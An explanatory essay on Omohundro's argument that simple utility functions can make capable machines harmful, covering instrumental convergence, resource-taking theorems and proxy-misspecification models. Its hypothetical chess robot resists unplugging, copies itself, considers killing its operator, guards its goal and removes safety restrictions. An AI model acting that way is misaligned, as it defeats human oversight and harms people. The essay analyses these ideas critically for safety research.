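# Why simple utility functions can be extremely harmful when nobody intends harm

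## What is a utility function, and what was claimed about simple ones?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how people and firms choose, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify what a machine should bring about. A utility function is simple if it has a short description, such as "the number of chess games won". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, 2014) that most simple utility functions would lead a capable machine to do harm, even if its designers intended none.

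Omohundro's subject was autonomous systems, which he defined in slides from October 2014, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014), as systems that act towards goals in ways their designers did not plan in advance. The slides also give a four-step recipe for building one: give it a utility function, give it a model of the world, have it choose the action with the highest expected utility, and have it correct the model based on what happens next.

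### Choosing by expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function is the number of parcels it delivers in a day. If it takes a route through a park, it has a 90 per cent chance of delivering ten parcels and a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck and delivering none, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If it follows the road, it is sure to deliver eight parcels, so the expected utility is 8. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore takes the park route.

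The calculation includes nothing else about the two routes. If the park route ran over flower beds, the comparison would still be nine against eight, unless the designer had included flower beds in the utility function or the flowers slowed the robot down.

### Why a designer would build a utility maximiser

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, used the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system. The engineers designing its weapon-control software might start with the goal of preventing incoming missiles from causing harm. That goal isn't enough to guide the software's decisions, because interceptions sometimes fail and always cost money. Each one takes two Tamir missiles at $50,000 apiece. The incoming rockets may cost a few hundred dollars, and many are so inaccurate that they land in fields. The software therefore has to weigh the expected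 cost of the damage against the expected cost of preventing it.

In an invented example, a rocket heading for farmland has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $10,000. Two interceptors cost $100,000, so the software lets the rocket fall. Another rocket is heading for a town and has a one in four chance of doing the same damage, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million. If interception works nine times in ten, firing prevents $2.25 million of damage on average and costs $100,000, so the software fires. When more rockets arrive than the battery can intercept, the software uses the same arithmetic to choose which ones to ignore. The software can make these comparisons only if engineers have first given it a utility function, which puts injuries, buildings and interceptors on a single scale.

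The theory behind the example began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They showed that if an agent's choices between gambles with known odds meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the result to agents that have to supply the probabilities themselves. An agent that violates the conditions can end up worse off by its own standards. For example, a purchasing program might prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pay a dollar for each switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting with C, it would pay to switch to B, then to A, then back to C, ending up three dollars poorer with the supplier it started with. Omohundro expected designers to avoid such behaviour wherever the task was important, and so to build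 systems that maximise expected utility.

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the preprint of the 2014 article, Omohundro (2013) named military and economic pressure as the forces behind autonomous systems. He also expected these pressures to take people out of the decision-making. High-frequency traders compete over milliseconds and missile defences have to respond within seconds, which is too fast for a human to approve each decision.

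The theorems support only part of the argument. They show that consistent choices fit some utility function, but that function may be enormously complicated and may give great weight to flower beds and bystanders. The argument also assumes that designers will write down a short function, which the theorems don't show. Designers might do so because a short goal is easier to state and measure, or because they don't notice what it leaves out.

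### The formula for rational action

Omohundro wrote the ideal decision rule as a formula. Time runs in steps from 1 to n. At each step t the system receives a sensation Sₜ, meaning whatever its sensors report, and then takes an action Aₜ. The rule for choosing that action is:

Aₜ = argmaxₐ Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, a, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₙ)

U is the utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of sensations. P is the prior probability distribution, which gives how likely the system considers each history, given a series of actions. The sum runs over every way the sensations might continue after step t, and "argmaxₐ" picks the action a that makes the sum largest, assuming the system will choose its later actions by the same rule. Each new sensation refines the system's predictions by removing conflicting histories from the sum, so the formula needs no separate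 term for learning.

No machine can follow the rule exactly in any but a very small world. With s possible sensations and k possible actions at each of n steps, a direct calculation takes on the order of n × sⁿ × kⁿ operations. For ten sensations, ten actions and twenty steps, that is 2 × 10⁴¹. At sixty-one steps the count passes 10¹²², which Omohundro gives in his slides as the number of operations available to the visible universe.

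Real systems must therefore approximate the ideal. Omohundro argued that as more computation becomes available, the best feasible design moves from fixed responses to simple learning, then to memory of past episodes and deliberation, and eventually to systems that reason about their own reasoning and redesign themselves. He held that sufficiently powerful approximations would show the same troublesome tendencies as the ideal, and that weaker ones would work to gain resources and improve themselves until they could act on those tendencies too. The claim about weaker systems is doubtful as a general rule, because a program that maps each sensor reading to a fixed response cannot plan its own improvement, whatever its designer was trying to maximise.

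### The claim of 2014

Towards the end of the article, Omohundro argued that harmful systems are easier to design than safe ones, and more powerful. "Most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour", he wrote, and it is "easy to design simple utility functions that would be extremely harmful". The publisher reproduced the passage in its press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*

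*Some simple systems would be very harmful* (Omohundro, 2013), an excerpt from the preprint posted on Omohundro's website, gives two reasons for the claim. First, once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, a person can make one harmful with only a small change to its utility function. Second, a harmful system has no restrictions that guarantee safety, so it can use its resources more aggressively and efficiently than a safe system, which would need more resources just to match it.

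The same excerpt sorts harmful systems into seven categories, which run from bad to worse on what Omohundro called one ethical scale:

- Sloppy: the designers meant the system to be safe and got the design wrong.
- Simplistic: the designers meant no harm, but the system has harmful consequences that they did not intend.
- Greedy: the utility function rewards control of as much of the universe's matter and free energy as possible, free energy being energy that can still do useful work.
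- Destructive: the utility function rewards using up free energy, as much of it and as fast as possible.
- Murderous: the utility function rewards the destruction of other systems.
- Sadistic: the utility function rewards thwarting the goals of other systems, so that one score rises as the others fall.
- Sadoprolific: the utility function rewards creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting them as well.

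The published article appears to list only six types of system, leaving out the sadoprolific system described in the preprint. The list ends with "sadistic" both in a press account of the article, Business Insider India's *Meet The Six Different Types Of 'Evil' Robots* (2014), and in Omohundro's slides from October 2014.

Sloppy and simplistic systems result from people who want something good or at least innocent, and the damage is not part of what those people wanted. From "greedy" onwards, the damage is part of the goal. Business Insider India blurred this difference when it illustrated the greedy category with a robot that always wins at Monopoly. A greedy system values matter and energy for their own sake, but this robot's utility function rewards winning a board game, and any matter or energy it gathered would only be a means to that, so it would be simplistic at worst.

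However, a designer can choose a damaging goal without malice. The definitions of the murderous, sadistic and sadoprolific systems all include something bad happening to other systems, so whoever writes such a goal has the victims in mind. The greedy and destructive systems are defined without reference to anyone else. A government might think it prudent to ask a machine to bring as much energy as possible under its control, and an engineer might choose that goal because energy is easy to measure. Neither would have to imagine anyone losing anything. Unintended harm can therefore come from greedy and destructive systems as well as from those in the first two categories.

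In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro proposed a way to build safe autonomous systems. Engineers would build a series of systems, each with a mathematical proof of its safety, and use the earlier, more limited ones to build the later, more powerful ones. He compared this to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. Most newspapers focused on killer robots instead. Omohundro (2014) reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that by late April 2014 the article had become the most downloaded in the journal's history.

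### Earlier versions of the warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had described the problem half a century earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He considered a machine that works out military policy by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, later reprinted both passages because they closely matched the forum's own worries about AI.

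The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* discussed superintelligence, meaning machines whose intellect far exceeds that of any human. He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a serious mistake in designing such a machine's goals. The machine's top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Omohundro's terms, this machine falls between sloppy and simplistic, because its designers made an error and the resulting goal is short and sounds harmless.

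Omohundro gave a general reason to expect such behaviour from systems with many different goals. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the design of a utility maximiser and would show four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues against the natural assumption that a system with a harmless goal will be harmless, and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. When he presented the argument at a conference, following a speaker on the ethics of military robots, he told the audience that even a chess robot could be dangerous (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives*, 2009).

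In the same period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Fake Utility Functions* that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function, any more than to compress a large computer file into ten bits. If he is right, every short goal omits most of what people care about. Omohundro addressed the separate question of whether a machine with such a goal would damage the things it omits.

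### Why intelligence does not correct the goal

Omohundro's argument depends on what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. The argument fails if a machine clever enough to convert the Earth into factories, as in the paperclip story, would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. The standard form of the thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something a system values for its own sake. Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" like two axes on a graph, where a position on one does not fix a position on the other.

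Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The formula for rational action shows why greater intelligence in this sense doesn't change a system's goals. A more intelligent system has better probabilities P and searches more thoroughly for the best action, but U is an input that no step of the calculation revises. A paperclip maximizer that learned everything about human suffering would predict suffering very accurately and still choose whatever yields the most paperclips.

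Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowledge alone can move anyone to act. David Hume thought that action always requires a desire as well. Bostrom drew support from Hume but did not want the thesis to depend on him. He argued that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom answered that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that excellent planning is what makes a machine powerful.

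Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they chose. He agreed with Omohundro on one practical point: it would be easier to build a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, than one with human-like values.

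The orthogonality thesis removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't predict harm. It leaves open which goals engineers will give their machines and whether their methods produce anything with a fixed and separate U.

### The parts of the claim

Omohundro's claim combines several statements that could be true or false independently. One is that a capable system with a harmless-looking goal would have reason to take resources that people need and to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Careful reasoning about a single imaginary machine can support this part of the claim.

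A claim about "most" utility functions is a claim about proportions, so no single example can establish it. It requires a way of counting utility functions, and different ways may give different answers. The claim that some easily stated utility functions would be extremely harmful needs only one convincing example, and the greedy system is the natural candidate. The comparison with safe systems is an engineering question about how much work each kind takes to build and how each performs with equal resources.

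All of these statements assume a system that maximises its utility function and has the power to act on the result. The first assumption might hold less well if the goal has a ceiling, or if the training methods companies now use produce systems that don't maximise any simple function.

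## Why would a machine with a harmless goal take resources that people need?

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagined a capable robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The function has no term for people, money or electricity. Omohundro argued that the robot would still pursue many other things to win more games. He sorted these instrumental goals into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

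### The chess robot, step by step

A hypothetical chess robot wins ten games a day and could run for another thousand days. If its operator unplugs it tonight, it wins no more games. If it spends one day making sure that nobody can unplug it, it wins 9,990. A robot that maximises expected wins therefore guards its power supply. Omohundro wrote that if the robot expects the operator to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the operator permanently, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder".

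He concluded that the robot would become a killer, but that doesn't follow from the argument. Although killing carries no penalty in the robot's calculation, another plan may still score higher. If an attack on the operator has a 90 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends with someone destroying the robot, it is worth about 9,000 games. If the robot can copy itself to another computer with a 99 per cent chance of success, copying is worth about 9,900, so the robot copies itself and leaves the operator alone. If copying had less than a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot would attack.

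The robot also has a reason to protect its utility function. If someone changed the function to reward checkers as well, the robot would play less chess, which is worse by its current standard. Omohundro allowed exceptions. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. In the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he credited Carl Shulman with another case, in which a system makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveals this to its rivals to deter them.

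More computing power lets the chess robot search further ahead, and it can use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Its utility function gives the same score to a game won on a rented computer and a game won on a hijacked one, so Omohundro expected the robot to break into computers and rob banks. He listed trade alongside theft and murder as ways to get what others have. The robot also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them.

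Even seemingly harmless improvements in efficiency can give the robot more reason to take resources. It could develop a better search algorithm once and use it in every later game. It would also shift computing time between its parts until an extra hour added the same number of wins in each. If it halved the energy it used per game, it could play twice as many games on the same supply, and each additional joule it took from someone else would add twice as many wins.

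The last step is for the system to redesign itself. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considered preventing this by denying a system access to its own code. He argued that a capable system would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what the first cannot. Under the chess function, a safety restriction only reduces the number of games won, and removing it carries no penalty.

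In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced each step to a single if-then statement. The one for resources is that if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then the system should get more resources. Almost any simple goal can replace chess in that sentence, except goals that Omohundro called "perverse", such as turning oneself off.

### From useful to worth the cost

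Bostrom gave the general pattern its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this to driving, where people are going to different places but almost all have to stop for fuel sometimes.

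Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also limited the argument for self-preservation to agents whose goals extend into the future, so a robot built to win a single game has little reason to survive until next year. Gathering more resources may also not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks efficient technology for doing so or has equally strong rivals.

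In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questioned whether machines are likely to pursue something just because it is useful. He pointed out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that machines would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) likewise found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought the claim might be of limited use for prediction.

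Omohundro gave his robot only one goal, so it lacks Thorstad's reasons for staying out of the bank. The example therefore doesn't show how much a machine would have to care about people to leave their property alone.

### A model with regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model that can answer this question for simple cases. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state at every moment. An agent has a pool of resources. At each step, it splits them between the regions and a reserve, and chooses one action in each region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up resources or bring in new ones. The agent halts after a finite number of steps.

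Only the final state counts, and the utility function adds up one term for each region:

U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state. The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total. Resources don't appear in the formula, so the agent gathers them only for what it can do with them. A resource can be energy, matter, a machine, a technique or whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

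The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens there. The chess robot is indifferent to a wheat field in this sense. It may have uses for the field, but the state of the field doesn't itself change the robot's score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the term "cheap lunch" for a plan in one region that may need resources but returns all of them and produces extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later generate more than that. The formal definition is stricter than the example, because every step has to return whatever went into it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources.

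### Three theorems about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved (Theorem 1) that if an indifferent agent has a best plan, and a region offers a cheap lunch that the agent can carry out without diverting resources from other regions, then some best plan takes resources from that region. Their proof adds the lunch to the original plan. The agent never has fewer resources than under the original plan, so it can still do everything it planned elsewhere, and nothing that happens in the region affects its utility. The result is weak because leaving the region alone may be equally good.

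Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the agent does strictly better by taking the resources. Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i supplies what the agent needs for a plan that yields more than u in the other regions. Then every best plan takes resources from region i, because a plan that takes none yields at most u in the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to region i, so it gains no utility by sparing it.

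Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. If the resources allow a plan worth more than u + Δu in the other regions, every best plan still takes them, because the gain elsewhere outweighs even the loss from having region i in its worst possible state instead of its best.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful because they state the conditions under which an agent would take resources that people need. People's surroundings must contain something that yields more resources than the agent uses to take it, and those resources must be useful for the agent's goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the Earth easily met the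 first condition. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold about another 100 million joules per square metre on average. Richer supplies in space would not by themselves protect the Earth, since an agent could take both.

### The Bit Universe

The same paper includes a small example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into X permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

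Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in region h, where every bit is 1, and every bit in region a is 0. To the agent, a 1 in region a is worth 1 and a 1 in region h is worth w.

First let w be zero, so that the agent is indifferent to region h. If it leaves region h alone, it has to get its energy from region a. It burns two of the four 0s there and uses the energy to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all of region h instead, it gets four units of energy and flips all four bits in region a, for a utility of 4. So the agent burns all of region h, although it gains nothing from the destruction itself.

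If the agent does value region h, each 1 it burns there lowers its utility by w. The table shows the best result for burning none, two or all of the bits in region h.

| Bits burned in h | Bits burned in a | 1s left in h | Final 1s in a | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 4w |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Burning one or three bits in region h never does better than the best of sparing the region, burning half of it and burning all of it. Sparing the whole region beats burning it when 2 + 4w is greater than 4, or when w is greater than one half. At w = 0.4, sparing region h is worth 3.6, burning half of it is worth 3.8 and burning all of it is worth 4. The agent therefore burns every bit in region h, even though it values each one at 40 per cent of a bit in region a.

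Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Without energy from region h, the agent can reach at most u = 2 in region a. With that energy, it can reach 4. The state of region h can change the agent's utility by at most 4w. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent takes something from region h when 4 is greater than 2 + 4w, which means when w is less than one half.

With better technology, the agent would have to care more about the residents' bits before it left them all alone. If each burned bit yielded enough energy for two flips, the agent could fill region a with 1s by burning only two bits in region h, for a utility of 4 + 2w. Sparing region h would still give 2 + 4w. The agent would now leave region h untouched only if w were greater than 1, which is twice the previous threshold, even though it would need fewer of the residents' bits.

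A high weight doesn't necessarily protect the residents either. Suppose region h starts as 0101, and the residents like it that way. An agent with w = 0 burns all four bits. An agent with w = 3 burns three bits in region a and spends two of the three units of energy turning region h into 1111. No weight preserves the pattern, because the agent values 1s rather than the arrangement the residents like. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that their agent would not leave the region alone whatever its values, because it would strip a region it did not care about and remake one it did care about.

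### How much would a machine care?

Thorstad criticised this model, under the name "Regional Allocation Model", in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argued that its theorems are about trade-offs between values, where an agent will drain one region if it cares enough more about what it can do in another. In his view, they don't show that the machines people build will care so little about humanity. He also objected that such models leave out the designers, who will choose goals with some judgment, and that they describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

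The calculation with w supports his main point. The model determines what an agent does at w = 0.4 or w = 0.6, but gives no reason to expect either value. The theorems are therefore incomplete evidence about AI systems in general.

The objection has less force against Omohundro's claim about simple utility functions. A function that counts only chess wins gives zero weight to the wheat field and the people who eat from it, so we don't need to argue anything further about the machine's character. Thorstad's doubts are then about whether anyone would build a capable machine with such a function, and whether the machine would follow it so literally.

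### Trade instead of theft

Other critics accepted that machines would pursue whatever is useful to them, but argued that cooperation is among the most useful things to pursue. J. Storrs Hall made this argument in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Its chapter *The Age of Virtuous Machines* illustrates comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

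In Hall's example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a slower neighbour can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and the neighbour makes eight doohickeys. The skilled worker then trades twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys and ends up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. The neighbour ends up with twelve widgets, which would have taken twelve hours. Hall concluded that machines would benefit from trading with people even if the machines were much more productive.

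The example assumes that the neighbour keeps the workshop. The trade saves the skilled worker half an hour, enough to make four widgets. Now suppose the skilled worker is a machine that could seize the workshop and run a copy of itself there, making another 64 widgets a day. Trade is the better choice only if the machine would lose more than 60 widgets a day by seizing and holding the workshop. Comparative advantage doesn't create that loss, though police, courts and angry neighbours might.

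The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same objection, that nobody who can take what people have, or force them to produce it, needs to pay them for it. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once there were cars. Even peaceful trade may not be enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the principle determines which work each party should do but doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover what a person needs.

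Hall made a better argument in the same chapter, that someone who conquered a rich country would destroy much of what made it rich. He cited a 2006 World Bank survey that put average wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person. Natural resources made up only $9,531 of this, and produced capital such as factories made up $76,193. The remaining 80 per cent was intangible, mainly people's skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. A machine that depends on human skills therefore has a good reason for restraint, but a machine that can do all the work itself would have little use for those skills. It would compare the value of the land and factories with whatever people could offer to keep them.

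Hall saw that the argument might fail if some machines became far more capable than the rest, since they would have less need to return favours. He also thought that any set of goals implies self-interest. When two agents with different goals can both use a resource, each does better by its own standard if it controls that resource.

In a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Mark Waser argued that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a pattern towards which intelligent systems tend to move. His argument relied more on the punishment of selfish agents than on the profit from cooperation. Waser restated it in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), writing that an agent that shows no concern for others can get away with it only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben (2008),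 summarised Waser's idea as the claim that social systems are unlikely to survive without some norm of cooperation. That may be true of societies, but a single member that no longer needs the others might survive without cooperating.

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made this reply in 2010, asking what would happen if the machine were too powerful for people to threaten. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon summarised a talk in which Fox argued that instrumental benevolence, meaning kindness that serves some other goal, depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward. Waser answered that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so sociability would eventually win even if nobody could threaten the machine. But he conceded that a poorly designed machine could behave like a sociopath "for long enough to be a problem".

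Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected a rational agent to trade and cooperate as long as doing so brought in more resources than force or any other means. Waser's view would then hold while the machine was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If the machine gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to do as it likes with the region where people live, it would take whatever action yielded the most resources.

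The theorems do not establish this part of the reply. An action counts as taking resources if it brings in anything new, so buying grain from the people in region h counts just as much as burning their fields for fuel. The theorems show that an agent will get something from the region, but whether it buys or burns depends on the numbers in the model. The model also gives the residents very little power to retaliate. Events in region h can destroy only the resources the agent has sent there and can't directly damage anything in region a, so Waser's villagers could never reach the agent's own land.

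A small change to the Bit Universe shows why relying on trade is dangerous. Suppose the residents of region h can give the agent two units of energy in return for being left alone, and w is 0.1. If the agent keeps the bargain, it burns one bit in region a, flips the other three and gets a utility of 3.4. If it takes the energy and burns two bits in region h anyway, it fills region a with 1s and gets 4.2. Bostrom wrote that the conduct of a machine that calculates digits of pi would similarly take a "sinister turn" as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. If the residents could punish a broken promise, or had more energy to offer in future, the agent might keep the bargain.

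Omohundro also thought weaker parties might survive by making conflict wasteful. In a 2009 summary on his website, Self-Aware Systems, he imagined each side making itself so complicated that its rivals would waste resources trying to understand it, which he called "Mutually Assured Distraction". The idea assumes that P is not equal to NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science which implies that some problems are much easier to pose than to solve. In the model's terms, the weaker party's region would no longer be a "cheap lunch". Omohundro claimed only that this would protect some weaker parties, which might not include people facing a far more capable machine.

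### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out retaliation because it treats the regions as independent, so what happens in one can affect another only through the agent's resources. In reality, smoke, rivers and armies cross between regions. This can be worse for people, since an agent might damage their region without taking anything from it, or better, since damage to their region might spread to something the agent values. The utility function also scores each region separately and adds the scores, so it cannot represent an agent that wants two regions to match.

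The agent is also a perfect optimiser. It knows how every region will respond to every action and finds the best feasible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that this makes it more or less omniscient. They expected a powerful system that only approximated maximisation to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but said that their model could not be used to determine when a limited system would begin to do so. For example, a chess robot won't hijack a computer to win more games if it never considers that plan.

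Finally, the agent exists outside the world it acts on, with no body or hardware in any of the regions, so nobody can unplug it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent death only by adding a special rule that the agent loses all useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. They considered rules like this crude and hoped for a model in which the agent was part of its environment. The theorems therefore apply best to resource acquisition and give much less support to the self-protection that Omohundro began with.

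## What happens to the things a goal leaves out?

In the Bit Universe, the agent stripped a region it did not value to fill another region with 1s. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more everyday situation, in which a person wants several things from one system but tells the machine about only some of them. Its opening example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too.

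### A model with one shared budget

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes. The person's utility function U depends on all of them, and more of each is always better. The machine has a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for U but depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The designer may have overlooked the others or may have no way to measure them.

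A state of the world s is possible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that rises with every attribute. The attributes therefore share a limited supply of something, such as money, space or people's attention. Once the supply runs out, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The machine changes the world gradually from a starting state, and the model requires only that the proxy eventually gets as high as it can, or keeps rising if it has no maximum.

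By Theorem 1, if the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the world settles into some final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose instead that the world settled while one omitted attribute was still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the world would not have settled. The theorem doesn't imply that the person ends up worse off overall, because the gains in the other attributes might be worth more than the loss.

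### Why early success misleads the designer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each gets a score, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

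Suppose the scores start at (1, 1, 7, 7). In the table, the first two scores rise together and the last two fall together.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This path is just one example of the many the model allows, but any machine that fully maximises this proxy reaches the state in the last row.

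Utility rises and then falls because the scores are squared, so raising a high score requires larger cuts elsewhere than raising a low one by the same amount. At the start, diversity falls at a rate of one-seventh of a point for each point of ad revenue gained. The rate is one point at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven points at (7, 7, 1, 1). Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by 1.86.

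A company that ran a trial as far as (5, 5, 5, 5) would have good evidence that its proxy worked. Ad revenue and engagement quality would be five times as high, and the designers would be better off by their own full standard. After that point, the proxy keeps rising while well-being collapses. The designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, so they can't detect the collapse. A weaker system that got stuck at a proxy score of 10 would have served them better than one that reached 14.1.

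From this starting point, a machine that optimizes a proxy made of any two attributes ends with two scores of 7.07 and two of zero, for a true utility of 14.1. With three attributes in the proxy, it ends with three scores of 5.77 and one of zero, for a true utility of 17.3. That is below the best possible 20 but above the starting 16, so an incomplete goal doesn't always leave people worse off.

### When the loss has no floor

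In the recommendation example, the damage stops at 14.1. Pushing well-being below zero would not help the machine, because the square of a negative score also uses up the budget. Theorem 2 instead covers worlds where lowering an attribute always frees something for the others.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads either to an impossible state or to one the person considers bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means that every attribute is bounded within it. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then however low we set u, maximising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower. If the first condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete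 proxy.

Suppose a factory's output and its neighbours' health can add up to at most 10, and a person values each unit of either at 1 up to the fifth unit and at one half after that. With 5 units of each, utility is 10. If health can't fall below zero, a machine that maximises only output raises it to 10, and utility drops to 7.5. If health can fall to −100, output reaches 110 and utility is 5 + 52.5 − 100 = −42.5. If health has no lower limit, utility has none.

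The loss comes from diminishing returns. If the person valued every unit of health and output at 1, trading a unit of health for a unit of output would leave utility at 10. But the hundredth unit of output rarely matters to people as much as the first, so the first condition is plausible for human values.

### Changing the goal along the way

One remedy in the same paper is a machine that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a well-chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the recommendation example, however, such a machine can do nothing, because with diversity and well-being held at 7, the other two scores are already as high as the budget allows.

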